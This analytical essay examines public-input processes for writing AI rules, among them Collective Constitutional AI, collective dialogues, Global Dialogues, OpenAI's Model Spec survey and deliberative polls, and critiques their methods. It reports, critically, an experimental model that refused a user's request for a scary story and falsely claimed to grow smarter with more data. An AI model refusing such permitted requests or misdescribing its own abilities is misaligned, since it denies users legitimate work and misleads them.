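Meta's forums gave the company percentages, and its staff then had to work out rules from them. Opinion mapping can also supply the wording for rules, because participants write the statements. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) collected statements and votes on Polis, turned the best-supported statements into a list of rules and trained a language model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered collectively from the public.

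The project used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written constitution. For each training prompt, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits one of the constitution's principles. Developers then train the model to prefer the kind of response the grader picks. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for Claude, so the experiment tested what would change if other people wrote it.

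### The participants and their instructions

A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not cover race. Two screening questions kept out people unfamiliar with the subject. Participants had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many participants were confused or wrote nonsense, even when the organisers tried to educate them first.

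Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But even a screen that required only having heard of ChatGPT would have excluded 42% of adults, and this one was considerably stricter. People who talk about AI at home may be more enthusiastic or more worried about it than others.

The web page invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It said that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that the AI researchers running it wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Participants could also open a list of frequently asked questions. Huang and colleagues describe no briefing on the arguments for and against possible rules. They acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to connect abstract principles with the effects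 of those principles.

Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 per person. The published accounts report an average of 34 per person, but this is probably the average per statement, since dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements participants submitted gives 34.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

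CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275, about a quarter of the total. Many of the removed statements were presumably duplicates or nonsense, but moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution could not give the model the means to do so. Whether an assistant should report its users is still a question of values, and a model that can send emails would be able to report them.

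Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The organisers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept those that scored at least 0.723, a little above the median of 0.70. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agree with it, or if 75% of one group and 97% of the other do.

The organisers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and were unsure how training would go with a very different one. This put the cutoff at an agreement level of 0.723, which nobody had chosen as the level a public rule ought to have. Matching the number of ideas is sensible in an experiment, but in a constitution for a real product, how popular a new rule had to be would depend on the length of the company's old rules.

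*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score protects each of the two groups from being outvoted by the other, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both. If 12% of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would pass comfortably.

Three staff members then merged similar statements separately and settled their differences by discussion. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four principles. Participants had often written the same thing without seeing each other's entries, and merging kept a repeated idea from counting several times in training. But it also discarded a possible sign of how much people cared about the idea. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the blog post that announced the results, says the team is unsure whether merging was the right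 choice.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the company's 58. Roughly half the concepts overlap. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often describe what the model should do than what it should avoid. Some are too vague to help a grader much in choosing between responses, such as the instructions to pick the one that "has the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable".

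Vague statements may also explain some of the agreement. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as

PI = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, about what a split of 87 to 12 would give. They suggest that public participation might therefore transcend partisan divides. However, they did not break the votes down by demographic traits, and party was not one of the traits they used in recruitment, so the data say little about partisanship.

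### The path of one statement

Huang and colleagues publish enough detail to follow one participant's words, "Never sexually harass", all the way into training. Staff made a choice at every stage:

| Stage | Result | Choices by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The participant passes the screen and votes on other statements | The population, the screen and the first statements on the site |
| Writing | "Never sexually harass" | The instructions and the 30-vote requirement |
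| Moderation | "The AI should never sexually harass users" | To rewrite the statement instead of deleting it, and to add "users" |
| Selection | The statement scores above the cut-off | The measure of consensus and the cut-off |
| Merging | It remains a separate principle | Not to combine it with others about harm or abuse |
| Rewording | Choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | The comparative form and the reference to users' views |
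| Training | A grader model applies the principle to pairs of responses | The prompts and the weight given to harmlessness |

The participant's version forbids harassing anyone. The moderators' version protects only users, so it wouldn't cover a colleague to whom a user wants to send lewd messages. The final version asks for a comparison between responses instead of banning harassment, and it bases that comparison on how users perceive them. This last change was needed to fit the training format, and staff tried to alter statements as little as possible. But participants voted before the final rewording, and nobody asked them to approve the result. A second vote on the 75 finished principles would have been an easy way to check them.

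### Statements that staff wrote

The organisers entered 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them had proposed statements that were out of scope. Seven came from principles in Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

Yet at least nine of the 21 seed statements ended up in the public constitution, several almost word for word. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One of these five, on respecting the rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is the first example Anthropic gives of a public principle that resembles its own. The resemblance is unsurprising, because staff had adapted the statement from Anthropic's constitution, which had taken the idea from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

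Both publications illustrate conflict between the opinion groups with the same two statements, which are also seed statements. One puts the common good before individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty before collective welfare. Both publications call them "public statements".

Participants voted on the seeds and were free to reject them. Seeds about obeying the user, prioritising marginalised communities and protecting free speech did not make the list. Nine principles out of 75 are also too few to explain an overlap of 50%. The seeds therefore probably had a modest effect on the constitution as a whole, but organisers should label them in the published result so that readers can tell which principles the public proposed and which it only approved.

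### How the public's rules changed the model

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its own "standard" constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data, the prompts and the random seeds.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
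| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score summarises how often human raters preferred one model to another. A gap of 22 points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

so raters would find the standard model more harmless in about 53 comparisons out of 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

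The models differed most clearly in bias. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which may reflect the principle on accessibility. Public authorship may not have caused the improvement, since the two constitutions also differ in length, repetition and tone. Testing a third constitution, written by staff in the same style as the public one, would help separate these explanations.

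Another test compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The model trained on the public's rules matched people's answers less closely than the standard model did, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its refusing more often to give opinions, which fits the principles on impartiality. People may reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics.

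Some of the models' answers show why it matters that participants saw no examples. Under one principle, the model should give the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the standard model wrote one. Participants who agreed that AI should not be scary were probably thinking of menacing machines, not ghost stories a user had requested.

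Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and added that it became smarter with more data. The standard model answered that its knowledge did not change after training. This popular principle seems to have led the public model to break several others about telling the truth. Huang and colleagues had left the model to resolve such conflicts. They also chose prompts likely to make the models differ, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

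No test measured how well the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated this for models trained with Constitutional AI. Some principles may have had no effect. Anthropic says that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

Choices outside the constitution also affected the models' behaviour. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous responses. Staff fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, a choice in which participants had no say. They found that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected.

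### Policies written through collective dialogues

OpenAI was also paying for trials of public input in 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes them as experiments in democratic processes for governing AI behaviour. Andrew Konya of Remesh and three colleagues took part in the programme and developed the procedure in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They used it to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts:

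1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learn about the issue on Remesh, respond to one another's views and say what the policy should be.
2. GPT-4 turns the answers with the best support across demographic groups into 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators choose 7 to 15 of them.
3. Experts comment on the draft, and the facilitators revise it.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people reads the draft, raises concerns and writes reasons for and against it. The facilitators revise it again.
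5. A third group of 1,000 people learns about the issue, reads the final policy with a selection of those reasons, and votes.

Each run took about two weeks. The cost of around $10,000 covered recruiting participants through Prolific but apparently not staff or expert time.

This procedure fixes two of Collective Constitutional AI's weaknesses by giving participants some background and letting the public vote on the final text. However, everyone received the same background material, and participants could not question an expert. The team acknowledges that the process suits only issues that people can learn enough about in a short time.

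The team reports that support for the policies rose after participants had assessed each clause, and offers this as evidence of deliberation. This evidence is weak because there was no control group, and someone who has just approved most of the clauses would find it odd to reject the whole policy. After the first and second dialogues, more people than before also said that the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions, but this shows a change in their opinion of the public, not of medical advice.

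The experts, whom the facilitators found through their own networks, made the policies more precise. An early medical clause required the AI to rely on "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor suggested a ranking, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the facilitators added it as a clause. In the final vote, 64% supported this clause, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. Expert revision can improve a policy while making it harder for the public to support, and a final vote reveals this.

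| Policy | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% (women, Black people, the non-religious, and those with a high-school education or less) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% (religious people who are not Christian) |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% (Republicans) |

The 72% support among Republicans for guidelines on vaccines is impressive, but the figures in the last column are for each policy as a whole. Four of the eleven medical clauses had less than 70% support even among all participants.

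The sample was also unusually keen on AI, and the team published the figures needed to see how much this mattered. These are for the medical policy:

| Attitude to AI | US public (Pew survey) | Final sample | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

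Weighting the three groups to match the Pew survey reduces overall support from 75% to about 66%, and the team warns that true support could be as much as 10 points lower than measured. The last row, which matters more for the claim to have found common ground, shows that the lowest support in any group would have been 54% instead of 70% if the team had also grouped people by attitude to AI. More than half of Americans belong to the group with 54% support, and attitude to AI is arguably a more relevant division than age or religion.

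### Ranking priorities and questioning the world

CIP calls its work on collective input into AI "Alignment Assemblies." It also held an assembly with OpenAI in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans ranked priorities for AI on AllOurIdeas. AllOurIdeas shows participants two statements at a time, asks them to choose one, and lets them add their own. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a participant would choose it over another statement picked at random.

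A participant on Polis can agree with both the statement that a chatbot should be as creative as possible and the statement that it should be as unfrightening as possible, while on AllOurIdeas she may have to choose between them. Such choices give a developer some guidance when rules conflict. But a statement can score high on AllOurIdeas without being widely accepted, because it only has to be disliked less than the alternatives. AllOurIdeas also doesn't sort participants into opinion groups, so one large faction can put its favourites at the top of the ranking. Anthropic reports that the Collective Constitutional AI team built a prototype on AllOurIdeas but switched to Polis at the last minute.

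CIP's Global Dialogues combine opinion mapping with an ordinary survey. For each round, CIP recruits roughly 1,000 people in dozens of countries from online panels and questions them on Remesh. Some questions are polls with fixed answers, and the 17% figure for AI romantic partners appears to come from one of these. Only the open questions, where some of the votes are predicted, are opinion mapping.

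A developer can use the polls to measure reactions to options that CIP wrote, and the open questions to look for experiences or objections that CIP had not thought of. Neither part provides much information about any single country, since 1,000 people from 50 countries would average only 20 per country. People who join online panels are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, especially where many people are offline.

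### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked several possible responses to the same prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those its rules implied and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it considered changes to the rules, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

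Participants did not vote on each other's statements, discuss anything or hear from experts, so the survey was a more limited exercise in public judgment than the other projects. But it avoided the problem with the scary story by asking about actual responses, which let participants see what they were approving. Huang and colleagues had recommended something similar, asking people to judge a model's behaviour in particular cases. The survey also dealt with rules already in use, so OpenAI could act on a disagreement by editing a sentence.

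### The projects and the five conditions

| Project | Representative public | Balanced information | Opposing reasons | Views after reflection | Faithful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly: quotas, but only people familiar with AI | No | Barely: opposing statements, no replies | No | Partly: open data, but no vote on the final wording |
| Konya's process | Partly: quotas, but a sample keen on AI | Partly: a short briefing | Partly: written reasons on both sides | Partly: votes came after the briefing and reasons | Mostly: the public voted on the final text |
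| AllOurIdeas ranking | Partly: a demographically balanced sample | Not part of the ranking | Barely: competing statements | Not part of the ranking | Partly: order of priority, but not acceptance |
| Global Dialogues | Weak for any one country | Little | Some, in other people's answers | Little time for it | Good for the polls, less certain for predicted votes |
| OpenAI's survey | Weak for any one country | Examples, but no briefing | None from other participants | Individual reasons, no discussion | Partly: OpenAI chose the changes but explained them |

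Konya's process comes closest to considered public judgment. A control group and a test of what participants had learned would show how close it comes. The evidence from Collective Constitutional AI shows at most that Americans who already followed AI broadly agreed with these statements on first reading. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming to represent the will of the US public and say that letting participants deliberate could produce "a more reflective public voice". Anthropic is less careful when it says that members of the public directed the model's behaviour through "an online deliberation process".

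### Use in deployed models

The model trained on the public constitution was an experiment. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's policy memo of December 2023, states that the company trained Claude, the model its customers used, on the constitution it had written itself. A small part of the public constitution reached customers in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it had added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights.

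No developer appears to have reported using opinion mapping to set the rules of a deployed model in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. The clearest influence by the public on a deployed model's rules in this period came from OpenAI's survey.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Konya's team recruited all its participants for about $10,000 per policy. Training a model may be a bigger one. Anthropic found it harder than expected and doubted it could have managed without close help from the method's original developers. Adopting a public constitution also gives a company less control than surveying people about its existing rules, where it can accept or reject each suggested change. The constitution commits the company to principles it did not choose, including "least scary".

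## Cases that used both methods

In 2025, two organisations used the two methods to ask how AI agents should act on people's behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) put the question to more than 1,000 people in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. In November, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll with 503 people. Both covered when an agent should need its user's approval, which makes them more comparable than Meta's 2023 forum and the Global Dialogues figure on romance.

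### Two projects on AI agents

| | Sixth Global Dialogues round | Industry-Wide Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 1,000, from several continents | 503, from India and the United States |
| Information | No vetted briefing or expert sessions | Vetted briefing, questions to experts |
| Contact with others | Rating other people's written answers | Small-group discussion by video |
| Everyday tasks | About half used AI daily, but almost nobody let it handle money | Participants favoured agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks |
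| High-stakes tasks | About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission, even if this made them slower | Participants were wary, but more open if there were safeguards such as final approval |

The figures in the first column come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, and the findings in the second come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The Forum's participants also wanted agents to adapt to local culture and, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, preferred agents to ask users about this directly instead of guessing from their location or language.

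Both projects found that people want a say before an agent does something risky, but this agreement is looser than it looks. In the Global Dialogues, people chose between an agent that asks and one that acts faster. Someone who would never let an agent touch her bank account would presumably still choose the one that asks. The Forum's finding is about whether people would accept such uses at all. Here are two imaginary populations of 100 people, asked about an agent that pays bills:

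| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Would never allow it | 10 | 60 |
| Would allow it only if the agent asks first | 70 | 20 |
| Would allow it without asking | 20 | 20 |
| Prefer an agent that asks to one that doesn't | 80 | 80 |
| Would accept bill payments with final approval | 90 | 40 |

Both populations would give the Global Dialogues result, but a majority would accept the product only in A. A company therefore can't tell from the 80% whether people want an agent that pays bills, or how often an agent should ask for approval. An agent that books a holiday could ask before every step or only once, before paying. The Forum's example of a safeguard was approval before the agent finalises an action.

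The Forum's first survey, taken before the discussions, would help show what deliberation added. Meta and the lab both summarise the findings in words, without saying how many people held each view or how many changed their minds, but the full report that Meta's page refers to may include those figures. If most participants already wanted final approval when they arrived, an ordinary survey would have produced the same main finding. If support for high-stakes uses rose during the weekend and stayed flat in a control group, the deliberation would have produced a result that the Global Dialogues could not.

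### Why the agreement doesn't settle which method is better

CIP's participants differed from the Forum's. CIP reports that more than half of its participants used AI daily for work or personal tasks, including 53% of those aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older adults. If these figures all measure the same thing, at least 73% of the sample must have been 35 or younger for the overall figure to exceed half. The same calculation with the figures for cities (53%) and rural areas (38%) suggests that at least 80% lived in cities. The lab describes the Forum's samples as nationally representative.

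Views also differ by country. In the Global Dialogues, about 32% of Asian participants trusted AI companies and fewer trusted their governments, while Europeans tended to trust their governments more than AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of the round, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, reports that the amount of oversight people want often goes with this difference in trust. India and the United States, the two countries in the Forum, may also disagree. Meta's forum on AI wearables covered the same countries, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Indian participants slightly preferred governments to set the rules for public places, while Americans preferred to leave the decision to individuals. A combined figure for the two countries could hide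 a similar split over agents.

The two projects were also not independent. CIP developed its round "in close partnership" with the Forum and shared the findings with it. CIP also helped vet the Forum's briefing. If the organisers used the findings to choose which safeguards to put in the proposals, that would help explain why participants in both projects talked about permission. And if anyone told the Forum's participants that eight in ten people elsewhere wanted to be asked, some may have followed the majority.

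Running the quick international round first makes sense as a way of combining the methods, because it can show organisers what worries people before they write a briefing. But it spoils the comparison between them. Stanford CDDRL says that deliberative methods give decision-makers more considered feedback than "a knee-jerk reaction". This pairing can't test that claim, because the quick reactions and the deliberated views were much the same, which could have several explanations. Permission may also be an easy case, since most people like being asked before somebody spends their money and don't need to deliberate to reach that view.

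The choice between the two results could still have practical effects. CIP is building tests that will use Global Dialogues findings to check whether agents act as people want, including how they balance asking permission against working quickly. An agent that constantly interrupts its user might score well on such a test even if people would prefer fewer interruptions after thinking about it. Running the same test with preferences recorded after deliberation would show whether the difference matters.

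Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, has said that a 2026 Forum will include more companies and a wider range of topics. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, which announces a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 Forum among its earlier polls. A second Forum on agents would be most useful if it repeated some of the 2025 questions word for word, because agents are improving quickly and opinion may change between the two years for reasons unrelated to deliberation.

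### Taiwan's deliberation on information integrity

Taiwan has used both methods, but in separate projects that are easy to confuse. vTaiwan used Polis, while the 2024 event on AI was a deliberative poll about how to use AI to keep online information trustworthy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the poll as "Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity". Participants talked in groups of ten on Stanford's platform, with the automated moderator, so the results did not come from Polis or vTaiwan.

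The organisers recruited people by text message, which is quicker than sending letters and reaches many people who have never joined a survey panel. But the topic made this method riskier than usual. People who have learned to ignore messages from unknown senders are probably worried about online fraud, and may well have strong opinions on what platforms should do about it. If they didn't reply, the sample would have included too few of the people with the most reason to care.

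More than 450 people took part, including 120 practitioners (people who work in the field). Practitioners can help a small group by explaining how a proposal would work, but they are not a sample of the public. If 60% of the other participants supported a proposal and 90% of the practitioners did, the combined figure would be about 68%. It would be better to report the two groups separately and to check whether members of the public moved towards the practitioners' views during the discussions.

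To compare the methods, the organisers could have randomly chosen half of the people who replied to the text messages and invited them to a Polis conversation on the same proposals. Recruiting both halves the same way would have removed the biggest weakness of the pairing on agents.

### Waves: from a borough to 41 residents and back

A British trial on adult social care gives a clearer picture of how a combined process works. Waves is a €1 million project run by the think tank Demos with two councils and several other partners. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first trial, in the London borough of Camden, which has four phases:

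1. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care.
2. Demos randomly selected 41 of these residents to reflect Camden's population. They learned about social care and discussed it over three online sessions, starting from the priorities in phase 1.
3. The wider public responds to the ideas that came out of these sessions. This phase was under way in January 2026.
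4. The smaller group meets again to consider the responses and reach its conclusions.

Phase 1 was an open question, not a full opinion-mapping exercise with votes and opinion groups, but it did the same job of letting many people set the agenda. The table matches each phase with the five conditions for considered public judgment:

| Phase | Conditions it mainly serves | What can get lost on the way to the next phase |
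|---|---|---|
| 1. Priorities | A representative public, but only if a broad mix of residents replies | Unusual concerns, when staff condense 1,200 answers into a list |
| 2. Deliberation | Balanced information, contact with opposing reasons, views recorded after reflection | The reasons behind the ideas, and the doubts of members who disagreed |
| 3. Wider response | A representative public, and a check on whether the ideas answer what people asked for | Why people objected, if they can only agree or disagree |
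| 4. Conclusions | Views recorded after reflection, a faithful published result | Remaining disagreement, if the group publishes only what it agreed on |

Because the 41 were drawn from the people who answered in phase 1, residents who never heard of the question, or didn't care to answer it, could not be selected. The draw can also leave out small groups by chance. If 36 of the 1,200 had an unusual concern, such as finding carers who speak their language, a simple random draw of 41 would miss all of them more than a quarter of the time. Their concern would then be discussed only if somebody kept it on the list.

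How much the 41 participants heard of each other's reasons depended partly on how Demos ran the sessions. A trained facilitator led some discussions, and participants ran others themselves, with software that prompted people who hadn't spoken. Some of the self-run groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Because Demos kept mixing the groups, people also brought ideas from their previous tables. Between 83 and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run discussions, which leaves about three to seven people who did not agree. One participant said that two others had "hardly said a word" because they seemed nervous. Several also found the self-run discussions too long, at 10 to 15 minutes.

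Returning to the wider public in phase 3 is the hardest part of the design to get right. Suppose residents say in phase 1 that they want to stay in their own homes. The 41 then learn what home care costs and propose more visits, paid for by higher charges for people with savings. A resident who sees the proposal in phase 3 hasn't been through the sessions and may notice only the charges. If she votes against it, the council can't tell whether she has found a problem the 41 overlooked or hasn't heard their reasons. Lafont raised the same problem about ratifying recommendations.

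Demos could reduce the problem by showing each idea with the main reasons for and against it and the number of members who opposed it. It could also ask people who reject an idea to say why. Phase 4 then gives the 41 members a chance that most mini-publics never get, to answer outside objections before they finish. But they will also be defending their own work. Having them vote on each idea before and after they read the responses would show whether the objections changed their views.

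### Designing a fair test

Waves cannot show which method works better, because each phase depends on the one before. A fair comparison would test each method separately. Anthis and colleagues used part of such a design when they randomised the order of their three processes, but none of their participants discussed anything with another person.

The organisers would begin by recruiting one sample from one population, for instance adults in a single country, and surveying everybody. Before learning which group they were in, people would have to agree to be free for a weekend. Otherwise the deliberative poll would lose busy people whom the other groups kept. The organisers would then assign people at random to four groups:

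| Group | Briefing and experts | Contact with other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | No | None |
| Opinion mapping | No | Writing and voting on statements |
| Opinion mapping with briefing | Yes | Writing and voting on statements |
| Deliberative poll | Yes | Small-group discussion |

Comparing the opinion-mapping group with the survey group would show how voting on statements affects people's views. Briefing one group before it votes is meant to separate the effect of discussion from that of information.

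All four groups would answer the same final questions in private. People who favour one of the methods shouldn't write the questionnaire alone, and it shouldn't contain only experts' proposals. The organisers could collect statements from a separate sample beforehand and use the best-supported ones in both the questionnaire and the briefing. One question might be whether an AI agent should be able to spend up to £20 without asking. Opinion on that is less lopsided than on permission in general, so deliberation has more room to change it.

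People will still drop out after they have been assigned, probably most often from the deliberative poll. The organisers should therefore survey the dropouts too and compare everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. Suppose that 60% of those assigned to the poll attend, that attending raises their support for a proposal by 10 percentage points, and that the others don't change. The average for the whole group rises by 6 points. Dividing by the share who attended gives back the effect on those who came:

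effect of attending = effect of assignment / share who attended = 6 / 0.6 = 10 points

This works only if the invitation itself doesn't change the views of people who stay away.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here p is the expected level of support, d is the smallest difference worth finding, m is the size of each small group and ρ measures how alike the members of a small group become, from 0 to 1. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the 5% significance level. To find a difference of 10 points around 50% support, with small groups of 10 and ρ = 0.05, the organisers would need about 570 people in each of four comparison groups, or 2,280 in all. In Meta's 2023 forum, 2,653 people finished, including the controls, so a test of this size is realistic.

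The last part of the formula is a particular problem for opinion mapping. If all 570 people in a group share one Polis conversation, a single striking statement written on the first morning could affect everybody. The organisers would have only one conversation, however many people were in it. They should run several separate conversations, preferably with more than one briefing, to see how much the results vary when the method stays the same.

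A difference in opinion between the groups wouldn't show which had judged better, because questions of value have no agreed set of correct answers to check against. The final survey would therefore need to ask factual questions chosen by people on both sides, and ask participants for the best argument against their own view. It could also include a general and a specific version of the same proposal, to see whether people who accept the general rule also accept what follows from it.

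The organisers should survey all four groups again after six months or a year. The shift in participants' policy views after America in One Room had faded within ten months, and nobody knows whether views recorded on Polis last longer. At the follow-up, half of each group could first read a strong argument against the answer they gave last time. People who had already weighed that argument would probably change their minds less often than people new to it. Stubborn people wouldn't change their minds either, so the organisers would also have to ask everyone what they thought was wrong with the argument.
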